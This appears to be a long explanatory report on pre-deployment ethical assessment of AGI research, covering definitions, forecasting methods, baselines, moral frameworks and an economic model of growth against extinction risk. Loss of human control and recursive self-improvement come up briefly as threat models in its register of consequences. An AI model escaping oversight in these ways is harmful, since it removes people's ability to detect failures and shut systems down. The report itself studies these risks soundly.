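# How to judge the effects on society of research toward artificial general intelligence before it is deployed

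## What is being judged, and why before release

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Research is AGI-oriented if its stated aim or likely result is such a system or a more capable one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all declared that aim, and their choice affects many people who have no part in it. Ethical assessment before deployment means judging such research while people can still change or refuse it. Assessors borrow from moral philosophy, decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain) and the reviews that governments already require for new medicines and large dams.

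### What counts as AGI

The idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is older than most of the companies pursuing it, and its definition varies. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, described AI systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels instead of a single threshold, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). ChatGPT already ranked as an emerging AGI on that scale. Other definitions use financial or economic measures, such as $100 billion in profits or world output growing at 10%. METR's *AGI*,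 a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, collects these definitions and adopts a demanding one, under which AI must be able to do nearly all non-physical work as well as experts, even projects that take months.

Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term AGI is unclear partly because it mixes two separate scales: how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them. A pocket calculator outperforms people at arithmetic but does little else, while the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) could do many kinds of task, though clumsily. Because of this breadth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with language models years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, denies that today's machines qualify, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not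 have to take in the whole internet first.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. No generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The makers of the puzzles warn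 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

More evidence may never settle the dispute over what AGI means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats AGI as a contested concept in the philosopher W. B. Gallie's sense, a term of approval that rival parties keep interpreting in their own favour. A survey some twenty years ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the technical literature, and the leading developers each use a working definition of AGI that suits their plans.

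A company facing a rule about "AGI research" can pick a definition under which its project falls short of AGI, or one under which AGI already exists and the project is nothing new. It is safer for an assessor to describe the project by the work the system will do, how humans will supervise it, and when the company expects to have it. The assessment can then proceed even if nobody agrees on whether to call it AGI.

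### Where the work stands in late 2026

Much of the effort now goes into automating AI research, since a system that could do such research might speed up every later step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the endpoint as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The company wrote that it had not reached that point. Its model Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but lagged well behind them in choosing which goals to pursue.

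In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that does clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take an experienced scientist several days. The company hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week examination of Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's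 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so anyone else who wants to judge such research before release has less evidence than METR had.

### An invented programme and its stages

Suppose a company asks to spend 18 months training a general-purpose system to do most of the company's own AI research. It wants to use the system internally for six months before selling it. Its reviewers estimate a 0.5% to 10% chance that the system kills everyone. The company, schedule and probabilities are invented and are not evidence about any real developer.

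An assessor could step in when the company proposes its research aim, during training, before internal use or before release. At the first stage, only a plan, a budget and a purpose exist. Refusing the project wastes little at this point, and the assessor can ask whether the purpose is worth pursuing at all, but must guess at almost everything about how the system will behave. Training (months 1 to 18) brings the first real evidence, because the developers can test unfinished versions, and an assessor can demand that training stop if a version fails. It also brings the first real risks, because thieves can steal a trained system that its owner never meant to sell, and a test that goes wrong can affect people outside the company.

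Wide internal use (months 19 to 24) counts as deployment, because deployment means putting a system to use outside its developer's tests. This stage is the easiest to misjudge, since the system looks unreleased until a customer has used it. During these months the system would be writing code, running experiments and shaping its successor. If the main danger is the system's effect on AI research, that danger starts in month 19. A pre-deployment assessment therefore has to be finished by the end of month 18, half a year before the first sale.

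Releasing a system adds whatever effects its customers have on jobs, competitors and one another. If those effects are harmful, a company that sells access can at least switch it off, but it cannot recall copies of a system it has given away as a download.

The verdicts can differ between stages. An assessor could approve training but refuse internal use until the test results are available.

### Why waiting for release can be too late

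In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the control dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they do not know how it will affect society. By the time they know, it has often become so entrenched that they can no longer easily undo the harm. The dilemma is most severe for what *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls experimental technologies, which people have too little experience operating to judge the risks and benefits from that experience alone. A technology can be familiar in some respects and still experimental in others. For example, engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience with waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

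AI research can become entrenched quickly, well before the public has adopted anything. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic reports, it wrote more than 80%. If a company in that position had to withdraw its system, it would need someone or something else to do most of its programming. The invented company would be in a worse position at the end of month 24, because six months of research, most of it done by the system, would have left behind code, methods and perhaps a half-built successor that few of its staff fully understood.

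People have tried two ways out of the dilemma. One is to improve foresight, so that designers can prevent harms while the design is still easy to change. Technology assessment takes this approach, as did the programmes on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. Van de Poel doubts that foresight can do enough, because surprises will still happen and forecasters tend to focus on scenarios that are morally thrilling but very unlikely. His example is "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet, which drew attention away from more pressing questions about nanotechnology. Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, later agreed that it was not very likely.

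Extinction by AI differs in at least one way from Drexler's scenario, which a sceptic might compare it to. Drexler backed away from his scenario, whereas leading AI academics and executives signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as METR notes in its briefing. The signatures do not prove that the danger is real, but they are a fair reason to keep it on an assessor's list, provided that it does not crowd out fraud, lost jobs and other harms that are much easier to foresee.

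The alternative is to introduce a technology in small steps, watch what happens and correct course. The philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom both recommended this for social policy, and van de Poel builds his own framework on it. It is probably the better way to learn about many effects of AI, such as those on legal work, which nobody can work out in advance. But it depends on people surviving their mistakes and noticing them in time. Nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, and a system that speeds up research leaves less time to notice mistakes. Small steps can therefore follow a judgement made beforehand, but they cannot replace it.

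### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How much an assessor can foresee depends on whether the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and have reliable probabilities for them, as an insurer does with a century of records on house fires. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities. Later writers added ignorance, where some of the possible outcomes are also unknown. Van de Poel observes that doctors who run a clinical trial usually know what might go wrong, even when they cannot say how often, whereas the effects of a new technology may themselves be unknown. The term deep uncertainty covers both uncertainty and ignorance.

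The invented programme contains all of these. The chance that a given number of chips will fail during training is a risk, because operators have records of such failures. The effects of discoveries the system has yet to make fall under ignorance. The chance of extinction falls under uncertainty, because the reviewers can name the outcome, but their lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of twenty and they have no past cases to check them against.

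The middle of such a range depends on which average is used, so it shouldn't be treated as a measured value. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 10% is 5.25%, while the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for figures that differ by large multiples, is about 2.2%. Switching from the first to the second cuts the estimate by more than half without any new knowledge about the system. The precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious harm before science has established it, is one response to this problem.

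Waiting for better numbers before acting is also a decision. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that nobody knows how to define AGI or whether people could control it, but holds that policymakers must weigh the dangers anyway.

### Four ways of judging right and wrong

Even perfect forecasts would not settle the moral question, because people disagree about what makes an act wrong. Moral philosophers have developed several kinds of answer, and a different feature of the invented programme matters under each.

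Consequentialists judge an act by its results. They compare what would probably happen if the company went ahead with what would happen otherwise, add up the good and the harm to everyone, and favour the better total. On this view a large enough benefit can justify even a chance of catastrophe. The judgement then depends heavily on who counts as "everyone", and in particular on whether people who might live centuries from now are included.

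Those who start from rights and duties hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. They argue that people have a right not to be exposed to a serious danger of death without their agreement, and the company has asked nobody outside it to agree. But a right against all risk would forbid ordinary life, since every driver puts strangers at some small risk. Defenders of this view therefore have to explain which risks are small enough, or mutual enough, to impose.

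A third family, contractualism, asks what one could justify to each person individually. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. This view does not add together different people's complaints, so slightly cheaper software for a million people does not outweigh the death of one person. A healthy twenty-year-old has a strong objection to the company imposing a one-in-ten chance of death, but a patient whose only hope is faster medical research may have a strong objection to delay. Contractualists have to compare the two complaints before they can judge the company.

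Others look first at character and responsibility. They ask what an honest and careful person would do in the company's place, and who will answer for the outcome. On this view, if the managers told the public about the 0.5% but not the 10%, they would act badly even if all went well. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older ethics dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries, but that modern technology has extended human power over the far future, and duty grows with power. He concluded that people must act so that genuine human life on earth can continue.

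These views agree more often than their defenders admit, and none of them justifies the managers' hiding the 10%. They disagree when a great benefit to many comes with a grave risk to people who never accepted it, as in the invented company's case.

### The order of the work

An assessor first establishes a baseline, which is what would happen if the research did not go ahead, and then traces the consequences of each course. The next step is to calculate whether the benefits justify the risk and how long it would be worth waiting for safer methods. If the probabilities are too poorly known to calculate with, the assessor turns to precaution. Separate tests are needed for consent, fairness, the right to decide, and the conditions under which a developer may in effect experiment on a whole society. Since the tests will probably disagree, the assessor also needs a way to reach a verdict when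 they do, and then a procedure for reviewing an actual project or model. If the verdict is unfavourable, public authorities must decide whether they may restrict research at all and, if so, whether to choose conditions, a temporary halt or a ban. The last question is what these methods can and cannot settle, which depends on how well each one works in the earlier steps.

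## Setting the comparison and foreseeing the consequences

Before applying any moral test, an assessor has to decide how much research to judge at once, what to compare it with, and how to foresee its effects. A developer who controlled these choices could make almost any project look harmless without saying anything false.

### How much to judge at once

An assessment could cover a paper, a training run, a company's whole programme or the entire field. Reviewers tend to overlook harms when they assess small units, though such units are appealing because they can be described precisely. Suppose that the invented company's programme carries a 3% risk of extinction, which lies within its reviewers' range, and that 200 papers and experiments contribute equally to it (these numbers are invented too). Each adds 0.015 percentage points. A reviewer who approves anything below 0.1 points will approve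 all 200, and therefore the full 3% risk.

Other harms appear only when many people do the same thing. Leibo (2024), in *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, a talk on testing very capable systems, imagines an AI assistant that books tables at many restaurants and then cancels the ones its owner does not want. Restaurants can put up with one such customer. If everyone does it, they have to charge for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone, because the old arrangement worked only while making dozens of calls was too tedious. His more serious example is a fishery that can last indefinitely if people fish with nets but not if they use dynamite.

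Leibo calls this an equilibrium selection risk. In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. A new technology can move people from one equilibrium to a worse one, or to a better one, and testing one assistant with one user would not reveal either change.

The whole field is too broad to judge at once. One verdict on "AI research" would cover both software that reads X-rays and a system that designs its own successor, and the benefits of the first could be used to justify the second. No single company can decide for the field, either. For the invented company, the programme is the best unit to judge, because one board decides on all of it and it includes the six months of internal use. A regulator who sees several such programmes should also assess their combined effects.

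In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) proposes that the assessor look at three levels within the programme: the technology (a set of related techniques), the artifacts people make with it, and the applications of those artifacts. People have used nuclear technology to make reactors, bombs and smoke detectors, which raise very different issues. In the invented case, the technology is a set of techniques for automating AI research and the artifact is the trained system. Its applications include designing a successor in month 20 and answering customers' questions in month 25. Reviewers who examined only the artifact might find the system well behaved and overlook what the company meant to do with it.

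### Compared with what?

Developers often defend their research by saying that if they do not build AGI, others will. This replaceability argument is a claim about the baseline, and it can be true, so an assessor should check whether it is instead of dismissing it as an excuse.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the company abstains, a rival has an 80% chance of building AGI, and that the rival's system would carry a 5% risk of extinction. The company is more careful, so its own system would carry a 3% risk. If the company takes part, it and the rival each have a 50% chance of building AGI first.

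| What the company does | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0.8 × 5% | 4.0% |
| Takes part, and the race goes no faster | (0.5 × 3%) + (0.5 × 5%) | 4.0% |
| Takes part, and the race speeds up | 4.0% × 1.2 | 4.8% |

If the pace stays the same, the company's entry doesn't change the total risk, because its greater care offsets the risk added by making AGI certain instead of likely. If its entry speeds up the race, so that both developers cut corners and the risk rises by a fifth, taking part adds 0.8 percentage points to the total.

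The company's effect on risk looks very different against other baselines. Taking part at the original pace adds the full 4.0 points compared with a world in which nobody builds AGI, but removes a point compared with one in which the rival is certain to build it. Under the second baseline, the company can present itself as a safety measure. At the original pace, joining reduces the risk only if the rival is more than 80% likely to build AGI anyway. If joining speeds up the race, that threshold rises to 96%. A company that defends joining by saying others will build AGI anyway should then have to produce evidence that they almost certainly will.

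Ordinary forecasts are little help here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. It recommends conditional questions, such as how different investments or diplomatic agreements would change the date of AGI. For the invented company, the assessor needs two estimates of the rival's chances, one if the company goes ahead and one if it stops. They could differ a good deal, since rivals watch each other's results, hire each other's staff and compete for the same investors.

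The argument is also partly circular, because the 0.8 in the example depends in part on decisions like the company's own. If the rival reasons in the same way, each cites the other as its reason for going ahead, although both might have stopped if someone had asked them together. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, object that many people treat the arrival of AGI as a fixed constraint on policy, when it is one of the outcomes that policy can promote or avoid. A company acting alone may have to take its rival's conduct as given, but a government with power over both does not, and it should include a world where neither builds AGI among its comparisons.

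The assessor should also ask where the money, chips and researchers would go if the programme stopped. If they would go into narrower systems for drug discovery, the assessor should count only the medical benefits the programme would produce beyond those of the narrower systems.

Even a well-chosen baseline does not settle whether the company may go ahead. When it takes part at the original pace, 1.5 of the 4.0 points come from its own system. A burglar who knows that another burglar is on his way may do the householder no extra harm by getting there first, but he still commits burglary. People who start from rights will object to the company's part for the same reason, though consequentialists may not. The example also leaves out the benefits of AGI, which people would go without in the one case in five where the company abstains and the rival fails.

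### Ways of foreseeing the effects

People who forecast AGI are often predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside a company, from when it is widely used and when it measurably changes society. The gaps between these stages can be long or short. American manufacturing took two to four decades to become more productive after factories began adopting electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2030 and one who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. For the invented company, the danger of losing control begins as soon as the capability exists, while most effects on wages would come much later.

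Expert surveys are the most familiar method, but their results depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2022, AI researchers' median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2060. In 2023, it was 2047. The 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 2116, even though a machine that is better than people at every task could presumably do every job. Researchers also tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions.

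Forecasting platforms combine many people's guesses and reward accuracy. They have good records on precise questions that resolve soon, but this accuracy may not carry over to AGI. On Metaculus, one of the largest, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a fairly undemanding definition. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, notes that subject experts often forecast poorly in their own fields and that skill in one field does not necessarily transfer to another. In one tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions, still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured argument.

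Forecasts based on projected growth in computing power have moved just as far. An influential model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 put AGI around 2050, and analysts who fed newer data into such models got about 2030.

Experts can disagree widely even about a well-defined milestone. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave a 30% chance. An assessor who consulted a few experts could have gotten either figure.

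Scenarios avoid the problem of dates by describing several possible futures in detail, without predicting which will happen. Military planners do this when preparing for an attack they consider unlikely. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way and attaching triggers to them, so that a plan is reviewed if, for example, AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

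There is some evidence that scenarios help people think of a wider range of harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who had read no story mostly named three kinds of harm: worse health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy. Those who read stories gave more varied answers, and those who also discussed them gave the most varied, including cultural and political harms that nobody else mentioned. On a standard measure of variety (Shannon entropy), the three groups scored 2.3, 2.9 and 3.7, equivalent to naming about 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm equally often. The experiment did not test whether the additional harms were likely, so scenarios are better suited to listing possible harms than to ranking them.

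Brey's anticipatory ethics combines several of these methods. The assessor asks engineers what the techniques can do and how they may develop, then uses existing forecasts and panels of experts to predict artifacts and applications. The panels should include historians, sociologists and marketing specialists as well as engineers. They consider how the technology might combine with others, who would want the result, and how its uses would vary between people and places. The assessor then checks the predictions for harms, violated rights and unfair distributions. Brey concedes that there is no secure method for predicting uses and that any list will miss many of them.

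How much an assessor should rely on predictions may depend on how far the research has progressed. de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, suggests that early on, when little is known, ethicists should mainly examine what people promise about a technology, who makes those promises and whose interests they serve. Predicted outcomes deserve more weight as the technology matures. So when the invented company applies for permission, the assessor should investigate its claim that automated research will cure diseases. By month 12, the assessor can test an unfinished system.

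All these methods involve judging the future by today's morals, which the technology may change. Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts*, calls an impact hard if people can measure it, agree that it is harmful and trace it directly to the technology, as with an explosion or a poisoned river. Soft impacts fail at least one of those conditions, and officials tend to ignore them. The contraceptive pill, which looked deeply suspect by the sexual morals of the 1950s, had a large soft impact because it helped to change those morals and so changed how people judged the pill itself.

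*Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink et al., 2011) gives a method for writing scenarios that include such changes. As Brey describes it, the writers first set out the current morals and rules around a technology. They then use arguments from past controversies to work out what people will say for and against it, and finally judge how the dispute is most likely to end. The paper's own scenario follows medical experiments on people in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030, so readers will soon be able to check it against what happened.

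The accuracy of such scenarios is largely unknown. Most research on how technology changes morals examines historical cases, as *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) points out before attempting a forward-looking study. Brey objects that these scenarios predict what people will argue about, whereas an assessor needs to know what they ought to argue about. An important issue may attract no public attention because the technology is too opaque. It would also be a mistake to approve a harm because people will probably get used to it.

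Simulation is the newest of these methods. In an agent-based model, a programmer creates many artificial people who respond to one another, changes something in their world, and watches what they do. To study Leibo's restaurants, one would make phone calls almost free and see whether the booking system survived. Leibo recommends this method because the artificial people will become more realistic as AI improves, so the test can keep pace with the systems it is testing, but he gives no record of correct predictions. Simulated people who have learned from past human behaviour may also be least reliable when a technology leads real people to do something new. Until such models have predicted some real changes, an assessor should use them to discover possible harms, not to estimate how likely those harms are.

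### A register of consequences

The assessor needs a register to record the effects these methods identify. The International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, has published a checklist that could provide its structure. *A guide for policy-makers* covers wellbeing, the economy, the environment, relations between states and the technology itself. Users are asked to consider every heading, even if they quickly rule some out. For AGI-oriented research, the register should have at least eight entries, each with the evidence for the effect and the stage at which it would begin.

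Scientific and medical gains are usually the main reason for going ahead. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues report that leading systems already perform competently in mathematics and medicine, among other fields. Patients would wait longer for the benefits, because even a correct idea for a drug has to pass trials and regulatory review. The register should therefore date a cure from when patients could receive it, not from when a system first proposes it.

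The evidence on work and wages is mixed and soon goes out of date. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of Danish workers, also from 2025, found very little effect on the wider economy up to early 2024. Both concern much weaker systems than those of late 2026, and METR's more recent estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace suggests that the effects could now be larger. The trial still shows why it is useful to measure the invented company's gains as well as asking its staff about them. The test of fairness covers who would bear any losses.

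Power could become more concentrated well before the company sells anything, because a system that does most of the company's research might widen the company's lead over everyone else. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, note that even the best universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies, which gives those companies a natural advantage in setting the field's goals. The assessor should record who could use the system during the internal stage and who could stop them.

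AI systems can be misused before AGI exists. Sarma and colleagues warn that less general systems may already be dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion, which is why several leading developers tie their safeguards to particular capabilities. AlgorithmWatch's research on recent German and Swiss elections found that chatbots' protections against misinformation did not work well for regional candidates. The danger begins during training, because a model can be stolen from that point on.

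Loss of human control is the most serious potential consequence, and its severity depends partly on how fast AI improves. Some researchers expect improvement to be gradual enough for people to notice problems and respond. Others expect automated research to make years of progress in months or weeks inside a laboratory, and still others think shortages of hardware, data or ideas will slow progress. Britain's Alignment Project, backed by governments and companies, thinks today's methods for controlling AI will probably be insufficient for future systems. An assessor should give more weight to tests of the company's own system than to surveys of opinion, and should ask how quickly staff could detect a failure and shut the system down.

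The effects on public knowledge are mostly soft in Swierstra's sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people who think of AI as a person may give it more authority than it deserves, and that institutions may use AI's supposed independence to hide human decisions. AI also makes misinformation very easy to produce. If the invented company's system does most of the research, human understanding of AI may fall behind.

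Energy use is easier to measure, provided that the company's promised savings are not subtracted from its actual consumption. The savings should go on a separate line because they may never come, while the consumption begins in month 1. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AI would need a lot of energy but would give back far more, even counting only its help with the climate. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if the promised solutions, such as fusion power, come too late or are insufficient. They add that lower energy use overall does not solve a local water shortage.

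The last entry is the possible welfare of AI systems, meaning whether their existence could go well or badly for them. In 2025 the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse listed the governance of digital beings among the great challenges of advanced AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the danger that users will grant moral standing to systems that do not warrant it. The register should include both this mistake and the opposite one, denying moral standing to systems that do warrant it, because a company that runs thousands of copies of a system would repeat either mistake with every copy.

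### Does speculation crowd out present harms?

Some critics would object to discussing extinction and water shortages in the same terms, because the threat of extinction may leave people with no attention for water shortages. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, made this complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed that writers would begin a sentence with "if" some technology became possible and end it by treating the technology as inevitable. In one of his examples, a writer starts with the fair question of whether withholding immortality would be like murder if we could provide it, and ends by accusing anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder. In another, the draft minutes of a workshop noted that paralysed patients with brain implants could communicate 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and suggested that at this rate they might reach the speed of natural speech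 by 2020.

Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on futures that are not credible. He contrasts such futures with global warming, where the public first became convinced that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

That is a good standard, and AGI has come much closer to meeting it since Nordmann wrote. He rejected, among others, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. Several companies now say they aim to build human-level AI, and they have budgets, schedules and systems that already do part of the research, all of which an assessor can inspect. Nordmann's warning still applies to later steps, such as the claim that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, and each of those needs its own evidence. But de Jong, who takes Nordmann's criticism seriously,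 accepts that even an improbable outcome may deserve attention if its impact would be vast.

The academic literature has not always kept to Nordmann's standard. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little consideration of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. Their search ended in September 2024 and covered only two journal databases, while much of the field's debate takes place elsewhere. The review gives good reason to check a paper's assumptions before citing its probability of doom, but it does not show that the danger is small.

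AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how people calculate them. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any present injustice, and it looks precise even though the 1% was a guess. Loi and colleagues also suspect that such calculations neglect longer chains of events, in which human rights violations weaken a democracy until it cannot deal with a catastrophe. They admit that establishing this would take empirical research.

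Their first objection is a serious reason not to let a single sum decide everything, but it isn't a reason to leave extinction off the list of possible consequences. The second suggests that the two kinds of harm are less separate than the dispute implies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar point from the other side of the dispute, arguing that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If that is right, someone who worries only about extinction still has a reason to care about present harms.

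Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and ask researchers to give up AGI as the field's guiding goal. They argue that the term suggests an agreement that does not exist, encourages badly defined experiments and hides value judgements. They say it also leaves the field's goals to money or luck, delays the question of what kind of generality anyone needs, and excludes the communities and disciplines that AGI would affect. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by more people. They doubt that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, because a single goal would still conflict with having many, and the word now encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it. They concede that they cannot rule out a version that avoids the problems.

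An assessor can use much of this. The invented company should have to name the problems it wants to solve and explain why a narrower system would not solve them. But if assessors stopped discussing AGI while companies kept trying to build it, the research would lack their scrutiny.

Whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms is partly an empirical question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. The headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained greater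 than their concern about extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the third.

However, reading a few headlines is very different from setting a government's priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction draws away funding, expertise or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, which is an important part of the argument that it distracts. ChatGPT may have caused both the boom and the worry about extinction.

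One concern could most plausibly crowd out another through funding, because a grant can be spent only once. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. To show that this left less money for people whom AI already harms, one would have to know what the donors would otherwise have funded. A developer that says others will build AGI anyway must answer the same kind of question about what would otherwise happen.

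## Calculating whether the benefits justify the risk

Once an assessor has a baseline and a list of consequences, the next step is to weigh the good consequences against the bad. The usual method is to calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that is opening for a ship. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. The expected number of deaths is 0.04, which is far too high to justify saving five minutes.

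AGI is harder to assess because its benefits could be enormous and come in different forms. To weigh higher incomes against a risk of extinction, the assessor needs a common unit.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones measures the value of life in years of average consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

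In Jones's simple model, society chooses how long to run an AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g and has a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and if people survive, they consume at the new level forever.

Write v(c) for the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, when people consume c. Another year of use gains each person g years of consumption and costs them, on average, δ × v(c). The same gain and loss recur for every person in every later year, so the size of the population and the rate at which people discount the future cancel out. Society should keep the AI running while δ × v(c) is less than g, and stop when

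v(c) = g/δ

That point arrives because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. They have more to lose, and extra income does less for them. How soon it arrives depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling.

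Jones tries g = 10% and δ = 1%, so g/δ = 10. Society should then run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. In the formulas below, c = 1 is today's consumption.

| Curvature | Value of a year of life | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
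| γ = 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of life reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold (ln c = 4). American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth a year, a 55-fold increase takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long with a 1% annual risk is about 67%. With γ = 2, consumption only has to rise by 57%, which takes four and a half years at the same growth rate.

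If the yearly risk δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 1.67% (10% divided by 6). With logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1% to that cutoff reduces the optimal period of use from 40 years to zero.

How much risk people would accept also depends on how well off they are. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept even the 2% machine. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

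### The highest acceptable risk

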